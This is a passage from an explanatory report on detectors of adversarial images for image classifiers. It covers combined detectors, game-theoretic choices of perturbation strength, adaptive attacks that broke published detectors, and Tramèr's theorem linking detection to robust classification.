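Each image thus becomes a point on a chart with two axes. To decide whether a point is unusual, AEAE uses an isolation forest, a collection of 100 random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks one of the two measurements and a random value at which to split the points, until it has separated them. A point in a crowded area needs many splits before it stands alone, and an outlier needs few. If $\bar h$ is the average number of splits over all trees, the anomaly score is

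$$2^{-\bar h / c(n)},$$

where $c(n)$ is the typical number of splits for $n$ points. AEAE learns from 400 clean images, for which $c(n)$ is about 11. A point that needs 11 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only 4 scores 0.78.

On CIFAR-10, neither reconstruction error nor prediction distance was enough on its own. The autoencoder's mean squared error on clean images was 0.00051, which corresponds to a typical error of 5.8 grey levels per value. If the autoencoder removed a perturbation completely, the perturbation would become part of this error. PGD's 17.5 grey levels would then make the mean squared error about ten times as large, while Carlini-Wagner's 0.75 would raise it by less than 2%. In plots of the actual measurements, reconstruction error did separate PGD images from clean ones, but prediction distances were equally small for both. Most Carlini-Wagner images had unusually large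 prediction distances and ordinary reconstruction errors.

AEAE's detection rates are in the next table, in per cent. The first three attacks have a limit of 0.1.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 100 |
| BIM | 100 | 64 |
| PGD | 100 | 98 |
| DeepFool | 83.0 | 61 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 0$ | 79.2 | 84 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 1.5$ | 84.4 | 60 |

On CIFAR-10, AEAE flagged about 10% of clean images, roughly twice the rate of most detectors that Liu and colleagues compared it with, so its lead over them comes partly from a looser threshold. NIC, which models the behaviour of each layer of the classifier, is a fairer comparison because it also flagged 10% of clean images. Averaged over nine attack settings, AEAE detected 95.6% of adversarial images and NIC detected 81.5%. Most of that difference came from FGSM attacks, where NIC detected only 44% to 58%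 of adversarial images.

The test sets were very small, with 100 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. Ten false alarms among 100 images could mean a true rate from about 5% to 18%. For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues report precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If the test used 50 adversarial images per attack, this precision implies a false alarm rate of about 28% in most of the tests and 46% in those with Carlini-Wagner. A detection rate of 84% is much less impressive when the detector also flags nearly half of the clean images.

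The autoencoder is a likely cause. The ImageNet version was trained on only 1,000 photographs, compared with 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 version, and its mean squared error on clean images was 2.5 times as large. By the same calculation as before, FGSM would raise this error about eightfold, PGD about fivefold and BIM only 3.5-fold, which matches the order of the detection rates. The prediction distance is also very coarse on ImageNet. A clean photograph whose label changes from one breed of dog to another gets the same value, 1, as an adversarial image whose label changes from a dog to a lorry.

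AEAE's advantage is its small size. It takes up about 500 kilobytes and uses one autoencoder, while MagNet may use several. AEAE takes a fifth of a second to process a CIFAR-10 image.

### Combinations since 2025

All these systems assume that an adversarial image has a noticeable perturbation, or that the classifier's answer is fragile or fits the image badly. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, 2025) challenges the assumption about perturbations. It reports that detectors with high scores on gradient-based attacks miss newer attacks that use generative models, which produce noise that is uneven and stronger in some directions than in others. Wang trains a detector on a family of noise patterns broad enough to cover those of unknown attacks, instead of adding another test.

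USAD, a method from Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), also combines two measurements. For the first, it adds Gaussian noise to images and compares how the classifier's features vary together afterwards, which captures differences in local uncertainty. The second measures another difference between clean and adversarial data. The first measurement combines both kinds of detector, because the noise plays the same role as in a minor-alteration test but the comparison is statistical.

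## What happens when the attacker chooses the strength of the perturbation?

In the tests so far, researchers set the strength of each attack, but a real attacker can choose it. An attacker who knows that a combined detector is weakest on medium perturbations will aim for that range, so a detection rate averaged over many strengths overstates how well the detector would work against this attacker.

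Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *How Secure Are The Adversarial Examples Themselves?*, treat the choice of perturbation strength as a game between an attacker and a defender. They call an adversarial example secure if detectors are unlikely to flag it, so security here benefits the attacker. The same four researchers dropped two of the game's assumptions in their 2023 paper on the Bayesian game.

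### The two-step test

The 2022 paper proposed the two-step test. In the 2023 version, an image must first keep its label after noise addition and denoising, then pass an ensemble classifier's vote on its SRM features.

The attacker controls only the strength of the perturbation, which is set by the confidence parameter $\kappa$ in Carlini-Wagner and by the limit $\epsilon$ in a fixed-budget attack. Raising either usually weakens the noise step because the image moves deeper into the wrong class, but helps the SRM step because the perturbation disturbs neighbouring pixels more.

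Zeng and colleagues plotted ROC curves for both steps against Carlini-Wagner and stAdv. As $\kappa$ rose, the noise step got steadily worse and the SRM step got steadily better. The noise step was worse at detecting stAdv than Carlini-Wagner, while the reverse was true of the SRM step, so neither set of curves alone shows which attack is harder to detect overall.

The defender also has one setting, which is how to divide a fixed total false-alarm rate between the steps. Stronger noise or a lower threshold for the SRM vote uses more of that total. A defender who can accept a 3% rate might allow 1% for the noise step and 2% for SRM.

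### Solving the game

The payoff is the detection rate, which the defender wants to raise and the attacker wants to lower, so the game is zero-sum. The table below shows invented detection rates when each side has two choices.

| Defender's false alarms go to | Faint perturbation | Strong perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise step | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| SRM step | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A defender who always favours the noise step will soon face only strong perturbations and catch 20% of them. One who always favours SRM will catch 30%. If the attacker always uses the same strength, a defender who notices can catch 80% or 90%. No pair of fixed choices is stable, since one side can always gain by switching.

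Both sides can do better by randomising their choices with suitable probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose the defender favours the noise step with probability $p$. The detection rate is then $0.9p + 0.3(1-p)$ for faint perturbations and $0.2p + 0.8(1-p)$ for strong ones. Both rates equal 0.55 at $p = 5/12$, or about 42%, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one strength over the other. Similarly, an attacker who uses each strength half the time holds the detection rate to 0.55 whatever the defender does. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can improve its result by changing its strategy alone.

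The 2022 paper assumed that the players move in sequence, so the second can respond to the first. In the table, a defender who must commit to a row that the attacker can see gets only 0.3, while one who sees the attacker's choice first gets at least 0.8. The 2023 paper uses mixed strategies instead, so neither player needs to know the other's actual choice.

Larger tables need a linear programme, a standard method for finding the best value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Let $U_{ij}$ be the detection rate when the defender uses division $i$ and the attacker uses strength $j$, and let $x_i$ be the probability of division $i$. The defender solves

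$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i x_i U_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

The number $v$ is the detection rate the defender can guarantee. There is one constraint for each strength, because the guarantee has to hold whichever strength the attacker picks. The dual problem gives the attacker's probabilities and has the same optimal value. Computers solve such programmes quickly, even for large tables. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses the same method to choose among whole defences, against an attacker who chooses among whole attacks.

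### Why medium strengths are attractive

The two-by-two table leaves out medium perturbation strengths and equal splits of the false alarm rate between the two tests. We can fill in both using the earlier bell-curve example, which has two independent tests and a total false alarm rate of about 5%.

| Defender's false alarms go to | Faint | In between | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test only | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
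| Both tests equally | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Minor-alteration test only | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

In this game's stable pair of fixed choices, the defender divides the false alarms equally and the attacker always uses a medium perturbation. The detection rate is then 64%. It rises to at least 87% if the attacker changes strength and falls to 52% if the defender changes the division. The equal division catches 82% of perturbations when averaged over the three strengths, but a defender should expect 64% because the attacker will choose the medium one.

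Dividing the false alarms between the two tests also works better here than picking one test at random. A defender who picks either test with equal probability catches between 52% and 54% of adversarial examples at every strength. But this advantage depends on how much a test can detect with half its false alarms. If weak noise exposes very few adversarial examples, a test limited to half the false alarms may be nearly useless, and it can be better to give them all to one test, chosen at random so that the attacker doesn't know which.

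### The 2023 experiment

Zeng and colleagues measured the entries in such tables on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. The classifier was ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network. All four attacks were targeted, with a randomly assigned wrong label. They were Carlini-Wagner, stAdv, IFGSM (another name for BIM), and MI, a version of BIM with momentum. At each step, MI adds the new gradient to a running total of earlier ones, which steadies its direction and helps its perturbations transfer to other networks.

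Carlini-Wagner and stAdv could use $\kappa$ = 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and the other two attacks could use a limit of 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 grey levels. The defender could allow the noise step any whole percentage of false alarms from 0 up to the total. With a total of 3%, each table had four rows for the defender's options and five columns for the attack strengths. The SRM classifier was trained on a mixture of attacks and strengths, because a defender would not know which to expect.

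Here are the equilibrium strategies at a total false alarm rate of 3%. The percentages in brackets are the probabilities of each choice.

| Attack | Attacker's choice of $\kappa$ | False alarms given to the noise step | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 5 (13%) or 10 (87%) | none (67%) or all 3% (33%) | 0.36 |
| stAdv | 0 (31%) or 5 (69%) | none (15%) or 1% (85%) | 0.85 |

At a total false alarm rate of 6%, the equilibrium detection rate was 0.80 for IFGSM and 0.78 for MI.

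A rate of 0.36 is low for a test with two complementary steps, since nearly two thirds of the Carlini-Wagner images get through.

The defender's strategy against Carlini-Wagner is also odd for a two-step test, because it assigns all the false alarms to SRM two thirds of the time and all of them to the noise step otherwise. A likely reason is that the attacker mostly plays $\kappa = 10$, which puts the image too far past the boundary for weak noise to have much effect. Against stAdv, whose equilibrium strengths are lower, the defender usually assigns 1% to the noise step and 2% to SRM.

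In every equilibrium, the attacker used only $\kappa$ values up to 10 or limits up to 4 grey levels. These strengths are in the middle of the available range for Carlini-Wagner but at the bottom for stAdv. What counts as "medium" therefore depends on the attack and the detectors. The 2022 paper also concluded that a rational attacker tends to use a fairly weak perturbation.

The two papers seem to disagree about which attacks are hardest to detect. The 2022 paper tested five and found that attacks keeping the perturbation within a limit were harder to detect than those optimising its size. In the 2023 paper, Carlini-Wagner, which optimises the size, had by far the lowest of the four reported detection rates. The IFGSM and MI rates were measured at twice the false-alarm rate, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the earlier order would hold only if halving their false alarms cut detection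 from about 0.8 to below 0.36. Changes in the detectors' training may have contributed to the difference, and neither ranking can be assumed to hold for other detectors.

### When the defender does not know the attack

So far the defender knew which attack was coming and had only to guess its strength. The 2023 paper also considers a Bayesian game, in which the attacker knows the method and the defender has only a probability $p_l$ for each attack $l$. Here each of the four had a probability of 25%. The defender averages the four tables,

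$$U^E_{ij} = \sum_l p_l\, U_{ij,l},$$

and solves the linear programme for the average. The attacker then picks whichever strength has the lowest detection rate for the actual attack, given the defender's probabilities.

For Carlini-Wagner at 3% false alarms, the detection rate fell from 0.36 to 0.20. For stAdv, allowing more false alarms sometimes made detection worse, with a lower detection rate at 5% than at 4%. Zeng and colleagues explain that the defender's lack of information led to a division further from the best one for stAdv.

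The averaging probably contributes to the loss. Each column of the average table combines the same position on every attack's scale, for instance $\kappa = 0$ with a limit of 1 grey level. The defender thus prepares for an attacker who picks a position before knowing the attack, although the real attacker can suit the strength to the method. A defender who allowed for this would give each attack its own guaranteed rate $v_l$ and solve

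$$\text{maximise } \sum_l p_l v_l \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i x_i U_{ij,l} \ge v_l \ \text{ for every } j \text{ and } l.$$

The average detection rate over the four attacks would be at least as high as with the averaged table, though the rate for any one attack could still fall. The drop from 0.36 to 0.20 therefore reflects both not knowing the attack and responding imperfectly to that uncertainty.

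*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) found that secrecy can also help the defender in a similar game without detectors. The defender deploys either an ordinary classifier or one hardened against attacks. The attacker cannot see the deployed classifier and makes adversarial examples on a substitute of either kind. For one attack on ImageNet, the target's error rates in per cent were as follows:

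| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Hardened | 34.84 | 36.41 |

At equilibrium, the defender uses the ordinary classifier 21.5% of the time, even though it is far more vulnerable to the attack suited to it. The resulting error rate is 36.07%. If the defender must announce a fixed choice, the hardened classifier is best, with an error rate of 36.41%. Keeping the choice secret therefore lowers the error rate by only 0.34 percentage points here, and by at most 1.04 points for any of the nine attacks on the two image collections. In the invented two-by-two table for detectors, the gain is 25 points. Secrecy helps most when each fixed choice has a weakness that the attacker can fully exploit.

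### Newer measurements of strength

The game depends on one test getting worse and the other getting better as the perturbation gets stronger. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with different detectors. Its statistical score uses small networks, trained on clean images, to rebuild a classifier's earlier features from its last ones. Large errors suggest an attack, especially if they occur in only a few layers. Its minor-alteration score applies a few learned transformations to the image and compares how much the output and the features change.

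To combine the scores, the detector converts each one to a position on a standard bell curve, based on its rank among clean images, and adds the squares:

$$\text{combined score} = R^2 + L^2,$$

where $R$ is the rebuilding score and $L$ is the alteration score. Because of the squares, a value far below normal counts as much as one far above. An image that is unusually stable can therefore raise the score too, as in the detector of Yu and colleagues.

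On CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues raised the perturbation limit for four attacks from 0.01 to 0.1 (about 3 to 25 grey levels). As the limit rose, the rebuilding score generally detected attacks better and the alteration score often detected them worse, though the details varied by attack. The combined score changed more smoothly than either. This supports the idea behind the two-step test, although Yun and colleagues did not let an attacker choose the strength in response to the detector.

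Some minor-alteration tests don't follow this pattern and improve as the attack gets stronger. Roth and colleagues weakened attacks in two ways, by lowering the limit and by keeping each value of the perturbation with probability $q$ and setting the rest to zero. Their log-odds test detected attacks better as either the limit or $q$ increased. If the noise step behaved like this, a stronger attack would be easier to detect in both steps, and the attacker would use the weakest perturbation that worked.

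Other recent measurements give attackers more reasons to keep perturbations small. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested EPS-AD, a strong recent detector, on transferred attacks of a kind it had not seen. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.94 at perturbation limits of 8/255 and 16/255, and notably lower at 4/255. Because the paper aims to improve attacks, it uses 4/255 as its main setting. This is also the highest limit that attackers used in the 2023 equilibria.

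People can also detect adversarial images. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports human trials in which participants did poorly on small perturbations but recognised most perturbed images when the limit was at least 4/255, and over 80% at 8/255. An attacker whose images a person might review therefore faces a higher risk of detection at 8/255 than a program's detection rate alone would suggest.

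Strengthening the perturbation may also add little to an attack's success. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) attacked networks that locate objects in pictures. From a strength of 4 upwards, the networks found almost nothing correctly. By then, the detector was almost perfect against three kinds of attack. The exception was an attack that makes objects vanish. Above a strength of 4, the detector did slightly worse against it because the networks had become more confident that the objects were background, which left fewer objects for the detector to examine.

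Attackers can also trade effectiveness for stealth outside image classification. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) studies attacks on programs that find groups in networks, such as circles of friends. The most effective changes to a network were also the easiest to defend against. At equilibrium, the attacker chose less effective changes that were harder to notice.

### What the game leaves out

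The 2023 payoff counts only images on which the attack succeeded, so it doesn't penalise a weak attack for failing often. Suppose a faint perturbation fools the classifier on half of all images and the detector catches 40% of those. The attacker then gets 30% of all images through. A stronger perturbation that fools the classifier on 95% of images gets 38% through, even if the detector catches 60% of those. The 2023 payoff would still be higher for the faint perturbation, because the detector catches a smaller share of its successful attacks. This could partly explain why the published equilibria favour weak perturbations, particularly since targeted attacks with a very low limit are hard to carry out. The game of Fenaux and colleagues avoids this problem by using the target's overall error rate as the payoff.

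The payoff also covers only a single attempt, so an attacker who can submit several images and needs only one to get through has better odds than the tables show. Even for stAdv, with its detection rate of 0.85, at least one of five images gets past the test 56% of the time if the results are independent. Limiting repeated attempts could help the defender as much as a better division of false alarms.

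Within each attack, the attacker can choose only the strength. A real attacker could also place changes in busy texture, make neighbouring changes agree, or combine methods. The detectors are also fixed, so the defender can't replace SRM with a stronger network such as SRNet. Giving either side these options would change the numbers in the table, and therefore the best strategies. All the 2023 results come from a single classifier, and the five strengths per attack are far apart, so a weakness in the detectors at, for example, $\kappa = 7$ would not show up in this game.

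A defender could instead try to rule out part of the range. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the lead of the classifier's top class over the next. If the classifier's output can change by at most $L$ times the size of any change to the input, a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of at most $\epsilon$ can change the lead by at most $cL\epsilon$, where $c$ is a constant. Because the wrong class was behind before the attack, it can be ahead by at most $cL\epsilon$ afterwards. A detector that flags every input with a lead up to that size therefore misses no adversarial example within the limit.

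$L$ is hard to find. For ordinary classifiers, any value certain to hold everywhere is so large that the detector would flag nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate $L$ near each input, so the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, their detectors caught every adversarial example within the limit, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of them.

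False alarms rise quickly with the limit. On ImageNet, with a transformer network and a limit of 0.1, the false alarm rate was 3.6%. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.5, one version of the detector flagged 93.6% of clean images, or 32.2% after adversarial training of the classifier. The guarantee does not cover perturbations above the limit, and 0.1 is very little for a photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size can change about 650 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image by one grey level, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.07 levels across the image. The faintest attack that Bonnet and colleagues used to test SRNet averaged 0.22. An attacker could choose a strength between the two, which neither the guarantee nor the SRNet results cover.

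## Do the detectors hold against attackers who know how they work?

Most of the detection rates so far come from tests against unaware attackers, who try to fool the classifier and ignore the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. They tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and defeated all of them.

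### Ten detectors in 2017

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than believed against the Carlini-Wagner attack, even when the attacker was unaware of them. The first stage of Li and Li's chain of classifiers caught 62% of adversarial MNIST digits but also flagged 37% of clean ones. The full chain flagged 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial images lay in a denser neighbourhood than their originals. The two-sample test of Grosse and colleagues could not distinguish clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images, even with 10,000 of them.

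One detector looked for unusual values in the directions in which clean images hardly vary. It worked on MNIST by accident, because these directions consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in a clean digit and which ordinary attacks turn slightly grey. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, clean and adversarial images did not differ in this way.

Five detectors added no protection against informed attackers, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner measured protection by how much larger the perturbation had to be to evade the detector. The table shows average $L_2$ norms for four of the detectors.

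| Detector | Images | Classifier alone | Classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

People begin to notice the changes to a digit at a norm of about 3.8. On CIFAR-10, even the perturbations that evaded the dropout test were imperceptible, at about 5 grey levels per value.

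The dropout test came closest to withstanding informed attackers. It resembles a minor-alteration test, except that it randomly alters the network instead of the image. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a partly successful defence. They worked out why it had failed, changed the attack, and reached a success rate of 98%.

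Keeping the trained detector secret didn't help much. In one test on MNIST, the attacker trained a copy of the detector on different images and made adversarial examples to fool the copy. These examples also fooled the real detector 84% of the time, or 98% with perturbations about a quarter larger.

### Rules for a fair test

Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a new detector test it on strong iterative attacks, because testing on FGSM alone proves little, and show that it withstands an attacker who knows how it works. Developers should report the detection rate together with the false alarm rate, preferably at 1% false alarms, and use more than one dataset, since results on MNIST often do not carry over to others. They should also publish their code, which was missing for seven of the ten detectors.

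*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the informed attack has to come after the design of the defence is complete, and that any later change to the defence requires a new attack. It also recommends counting the best attack for each image. If two attacks each evade a detector on a different half of a set of images, reporting them separately suggests that the detector protects 50%, but an attacker who can try both gets every image through.

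These rules are hard to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, whose developers had all already tried informed attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such attacks cannot be automated. A failed informed attack is therefore evidence of a detector's robustness only to the extent that someone seriously tried to make the attack succeed.

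### Matching the statistics of clean images

A statistical detector works only if adversarial images differ from clean ones in whatever it measures. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar et al., 2022) tests whether this difference is unavoidable, using an attack that produces images whose features, taken together, follow the same distribution as those of clean images.

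They tried it on four detectors that judge single images, using a ResNet-50 classifier, CIFAR-10 and a perturbation limit of about 8 grey levels. Two of the detectors, kernel density and the log-odds test, appeared earlier in this report. The log-odds test measures how added noise shifts the classifier's scores. I-Defender models each class's features as a mixture of bell curves, and JTLA compares an image with its nearest neighbours at many layers. The table gives each detector's false alarm rate when it is set to catch 95% of adversarial images, a rate that would be 95% for random guessing.

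| Detector | PGD, unaware | Attack of Kaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% |
| Log-odds test | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% |

None of these detectors performs well enough to be usable in the right-hand column, although JTLA's performance was already poor. The result for the log-odds test is the most interesting because Kaya and colleagues did not adapt their attack to it. An image whose features look ordinary at every layer probably also responds to noise more like a clean image. If so, the two kinds of detector are less independent against an informed attacker than against an unaware one.

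Tests that compare whole sets of images can detect the new attack, but they need large samples. They detected ordinary attacks every time with 50 images. With 100 images from the new attack, their detection rate at any one layer was at most 3%, no higher than chance. The best test reached 78% when it had 1,000 adversarial images to compare and another 1,000 for tuning, but few defenders will ever have that many from a single attacker.

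Hiding the classifier from attackers helped more than any of the detectors. When Kaya and colleagues made adversarial images on one ResNet-50 and used them against another, their success rate fell from 97% to 46%. With 100 images, the detection rate at the most revealing layer rose from 3% to 84%.

### Repairing the log-odds test

Roth and colleagues, whose log-odds test is a minor-alteration test, suggested that an informed attacker would look for perturbations that survive noise. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, with the same limit of 8/255. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detection rate fell from 99.9% to 48.8%, which would still be respectable for a detector under direct attack.

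They then made adversarial images whose logits, with and without noise, resemble those of clean images in the target class. The detection rate fell to 2.2% or less at every noise level they tried. The perturbation limit was unchanged, and the attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the defence. They replaced the fixed test with a small neural network that takes the logits as input. It caught 100% of the ordinary attacks but at most 1.6% of the new ones. Training this network on the new attack raised its detection rate to 62.7%, but an attack that targeted the retrained network lowered the rate to 1.7%. Finally, they alternated between attacking and retraining the network for many rounds, and the resulting detector caught 2.9% of the examples from a fresh attack.

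All these detection rates are measured at a 5% false-alarm rate, so flagging images at random would have caught 5% of the adversarial ones. The trained detectors scored the adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the statistics of logits cannot be used for detection. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one classifier, one image collection and small detectors trained on about 800 images, although every repair failed in the same way. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) returns to the idea of training a detector on attacks aimed at it. Given the failures with logits, any such detector should be judged by how it performs against an attack designed after it is trained.

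### Is a pair harder to evade?

Combining the two kinds of detector could plausibly stop attackers who know how they work. A stronger perturbation usually makes a noise test easier to evade but a statistical test harder, so an attack that evades one detector is more likely to be caught by the other.

Experiments by Kaya and colleagues show a similar pattern. Detectors can examine any layer of a classifier. An attack designed to evade a detector at the fifth layer cut detection there to 3%, but a detector at the fourteenth layer still caught all of the same images, as the argument predicts. When the attack accounted for all the layers at once, detection fell to between 0% and 3% at every layer, and the attack still succeeded on 97% of images.

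The argument shows only that one detector will catch an attacker who plans only for the other. Saying that a pair is safe is a much stronger claim, because it requires that hardly any images within the permitted perturbation strength fool the classifier and pass both tests.

Combined defences have a poor record against attackers who know how they work. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied three such defences, two of which had components designed to work well together. An informed attacker beat all three with little distortion. In 2020, an informed attack also defeated the detector of Yu and colleagues, which uses two opposing criteria. *ATHENA* (2020), which concerns robust classification rather than detection, reports that two or three ways of transforming an image rarely work against every kind of attacker. It proposes a large and varied collection of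 weak defences instead.

A single attack method can also defeat quite different kinds of detectors. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) used the same method on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The four included the SPAM detector from the 2019 steganalysis paper and the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, which relies on adversarial images being unusually sensitive to change, as minor-alteration tests do. For all four, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and the area under the detector's ROC curve fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

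Bryniarski and colleagues also explain why earlier informed attacks had often failed. An attacker with two aims can easily overshoot one and miss the other, for example by producing an image that gets past the detector but that the classifier still labels correctly. They call this "perturbation waste", and it can make a detector look strong when the attack was just poorly designed. For one of the four detectors they tested, the developers had reported that informed attackers succeeded 2% of the time. The new attack succeeded 100% of the time under the same limit, with 5% false alarms. A pair of detectors gives the attacker three aims to balance, so a poorly designed attack should fail even more often and make the pair look even stronger than it is.

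However, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked each detector separately. They evaded SPAM and a sensitivity test, but did not test how hard it is to evade both with the same image. The best evidence for pairing them comes from the dropout test, a sensitivity test that forced the attacker to raise the perturbation to about 5 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10. At that strength, statistical detectors begin to do well against unaware attackers. A pair may well make attacks harder, but a defender who wants to rely on that would have to measure it with an attack on both detectors at once.

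### Was the attack on PACA strong enough?

PACA is a combined detector that adds a score for the image to a score for the classifier's gradients. To test it against attackers who know how it works, Chen and colleagues used a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack designed to evade PACA as well as fool the classifier.

| Images | Attack | Success rate | Average $L_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Classifier only | 77.8% | 0.1430 |
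| ImageNet | Classifier and PACA | 7.0% | 0.1594 |
| Caltech-256 | Classifier only | 77.5% | 0.1463 |
| Caltech-256 | Classifier and PACA | 8.9% | 0.1600 |

They conclude that PACA makes the classifier harder to attack. If the 7% reflects what an informed attacker can do, PACA is by far the most successful detector in this section.

The attack's 77.8% success rate against a classifier with no detector looks suspiciously low, since this attack normally succeeds almost every time. The rate may be low because images that were misclassified before the attack counted as failures. If so, the attack succeeded on nearly all the other images, since the two classifiers were 78% and 79% accurate.

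The perturbation sizes are a more serious problem. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so an attacker who fails with a small perturbation can try a larger one. Yet the average norm rose by only 11% on ImageNet and 9% on Caltech-256. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a norm of 0.1594 on an image of this size is about 0.1 grey levels per value. A perturbation ten times as large would still have changed each value by only about one level, so the attack evidently stopped long before its changes would have become visible.

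The attack also gave fixed, equal weight to keeping the perturbation small, fooling the classifier and evading PACA. Chen and colleagues don't report trying other weights or a different attack when this one failed. Bryniarski and colleagues would expect wasted effort in this situation, and Carlini and Wagner went from 60% of images detected to 98% success in the same situation. Chen and colleagues also don't give PACA's false alarm rate in this test.

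Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, use a simpler detector built on nearly the same signal. It flags an image if the classifier's output changes too steeply around it, as measured by the norm of the output's gradient. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 6% of clean images, 96% of PGD images and every Carlini-Wagner image. An informed version of the Carlini-Wagner attack evaded it 78% of the time.

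The informed attack needed larger perturbations to evade detection, with a median norm of 0.81 compared with 0.34 for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, or roughly 3.7 and 1.6 grey levels per value. Finlay and colleagues apparently used a classifier they had trained to be less sensitive to small changes, which already made it harder to attack.

The two experiments differ too much to show that PACA would be just as easy to evade. PACA also examines the pixels, and it learns what to look for instead of applying one threshold. But the attacker usually succeeded when the perturbation more than doubled and usually failed when it grew by a tenth, so the 7% is best read as the success rate of one attack. A better test would let the perturbation grow until it is almost visible and report the success rate at each size.

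### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

So many detectors have failed that the failures may have a common cause. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves a theorem that connects detection to the older problem of building a classifier that labels adversarial images correctly.

Call a detector, together with its classifier, robust on an image up to a distance $\epsilon$ if two conditions hold. It accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to $\epsilon/2$. Given an image that may have been altered by up to $\epsilon/2$, the new classifier works as follows:

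1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts the image, it returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, it searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that one.

The search always finds an image, because the clean original lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the input and the detector accepts it. The image it finds lies at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the label is correct.

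Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one. It corrects 010 to 000, the nearest valid message.

The theorem gives a quick check on published claims. Suppose a detector protects 90% of CIFAR-10 images against every perturbation up to 8/255. The theorem then implies that some classifier can label 90% of them correctly under perturbations up to 4/255. The best known figure in 2021, without extra training data, was about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. None of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough, and later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

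The theorem applies to combined detectors. It holds regardless of how a detector reaches its decision, so a two-step test that rejects any image that fails either step counts as a single detector.

The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. With the classifier from 2021, this would protect about 79% of images against perturbations of up to 8/255, but it might reject or mislabel as many as 21% of clean images, more than most users would accept.

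The theorem's classifier can't be built in practice, because the search in step 2 is far too slow to run with a real neural network. A defender might have a good detector and still be unable to build the matching classifier. Tramèr responds that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing time does, and the construction needs no more data than the detector. The check on published claims depends on this judgement about the evidence in 2021, although the theorem does not.

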